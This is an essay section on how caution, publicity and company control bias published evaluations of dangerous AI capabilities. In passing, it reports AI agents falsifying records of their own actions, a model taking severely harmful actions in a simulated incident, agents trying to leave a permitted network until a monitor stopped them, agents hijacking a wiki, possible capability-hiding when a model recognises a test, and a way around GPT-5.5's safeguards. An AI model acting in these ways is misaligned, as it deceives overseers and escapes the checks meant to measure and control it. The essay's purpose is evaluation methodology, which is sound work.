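Test accidents can also alarm legislators. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and cited the breach as an example. Evaluators who work for a developer may also seem to be attacking a competitor, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3, or advertising their own product. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko warned that companies using such incidents for marketing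 are "playing with fire".

It is harder to show that fear of these consequences changes what evaluators do. A university might well drop a project after seeing what happened in Minnesota or Zurich, but abandoned tests leave no public record, so we can only guess how often this happens.

The evidence about what evaluators publish is better. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected how they worded and redacted it, though they stand by their conclusions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story, also reports that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it. Protecting its reputation is a plausible motive, but the story does not establish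 one.

### How caution and publicity bias the results

Containment tends to lower the measured capability, while high results can attract more publicity. For example, suppose 20 teams measure the uplift from the same open-weight model in isolated tests, where the true uplift is 5 percentage points and chance errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the teams publish only results above 10 points, about three of them will publish, with an average of roughly 12.6 points.

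If a real attacker, with internet access and no supervision, would gain 15 points, the published average is too low, even though only the most alarming results were published. If the attacker would gain 8 points, the average is too high. A reader who knows only the published figures can't tell which error is larger.

The strength of this selection is uncertain. The coverage of PromptLock suggests that the press prefers frightening demonstrations, but researchers also publish reassuring results. RAND's early study of attack plans and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues both reported no clear effect. OpenAI's silence about the wiki also shows that an organisation may have reason to keep an alarming result quiet. If tests were registered in advance, readers could see which ones never produced a report.

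Safety measures can also distort a single score. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 20 succeed and 70 fail, and a monitor stops the other 10 because the agent tried to leave the permitted network. Counting those 10 as failures gives a success rate of 20%, and leaving them out gives about 22%. If a real attacker would have succeeded by the forbidden route every time, the rate would be 30%. The evaluator can publish the range from 20% to 30% instead of choosing one figure.

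Impossible tasks lower scores too. If none of the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks has a solution, even a perfect agent would score only 78%. Cheating raises them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification it observed reached the logs used for grading. An evaluator who relied only on an agent's own account could have credited the agent with work it had not done.

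A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Misuse risk depends little on whether a model would attack strangers on its own initiative, because a criminal would tell it to. A model that hid its capabilities when it suspected a test would be a much bigger problem for measuring that risk.

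### Government testers, outside reviewers and staged disclosure

Government institutes can test dangerous abilities without selling a competing model, and some can use classified knowledge. But they can lose control of a test, as AISI's incident shows, and they depend on developers for access to closed models. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version.

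Vetted access lets trusted outsiders see details that would be dangerous to publish. Guan and colleagues plan to offer it for their worm, and OpenAI could do the same for its modified gpt-oss. However, whoever chooses the reviewers may prefer friendly ones, and each additional person with access could leak the material.

The value of outside review depends on its terms. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the questions and dates and could redact confidential information. There were so many records that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

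Companies have kept similar control over other reviews. OpenAI had to approve METR (2026)'s evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it removed nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, so readers can at least see how far they must take its conclusions on trust. Evaluators of an open-weight model need such an agreement only before the model is released.

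Staged disclosure means publishing urgent facts first and the rest later. Victims and software makers need to know quickly what was affected, but explanations take longer, and an early one may have to be withdrawn, as Anthropic's claim about its models' beliefs was. A first notice is more reliable if it reports only what happened. The final stage would normally be publishing the full method. That may never be safe for a scaffold or a fine-tuning recipe that works on weights already in circulation, and readers will then have to trust the few people allowed to check the result.
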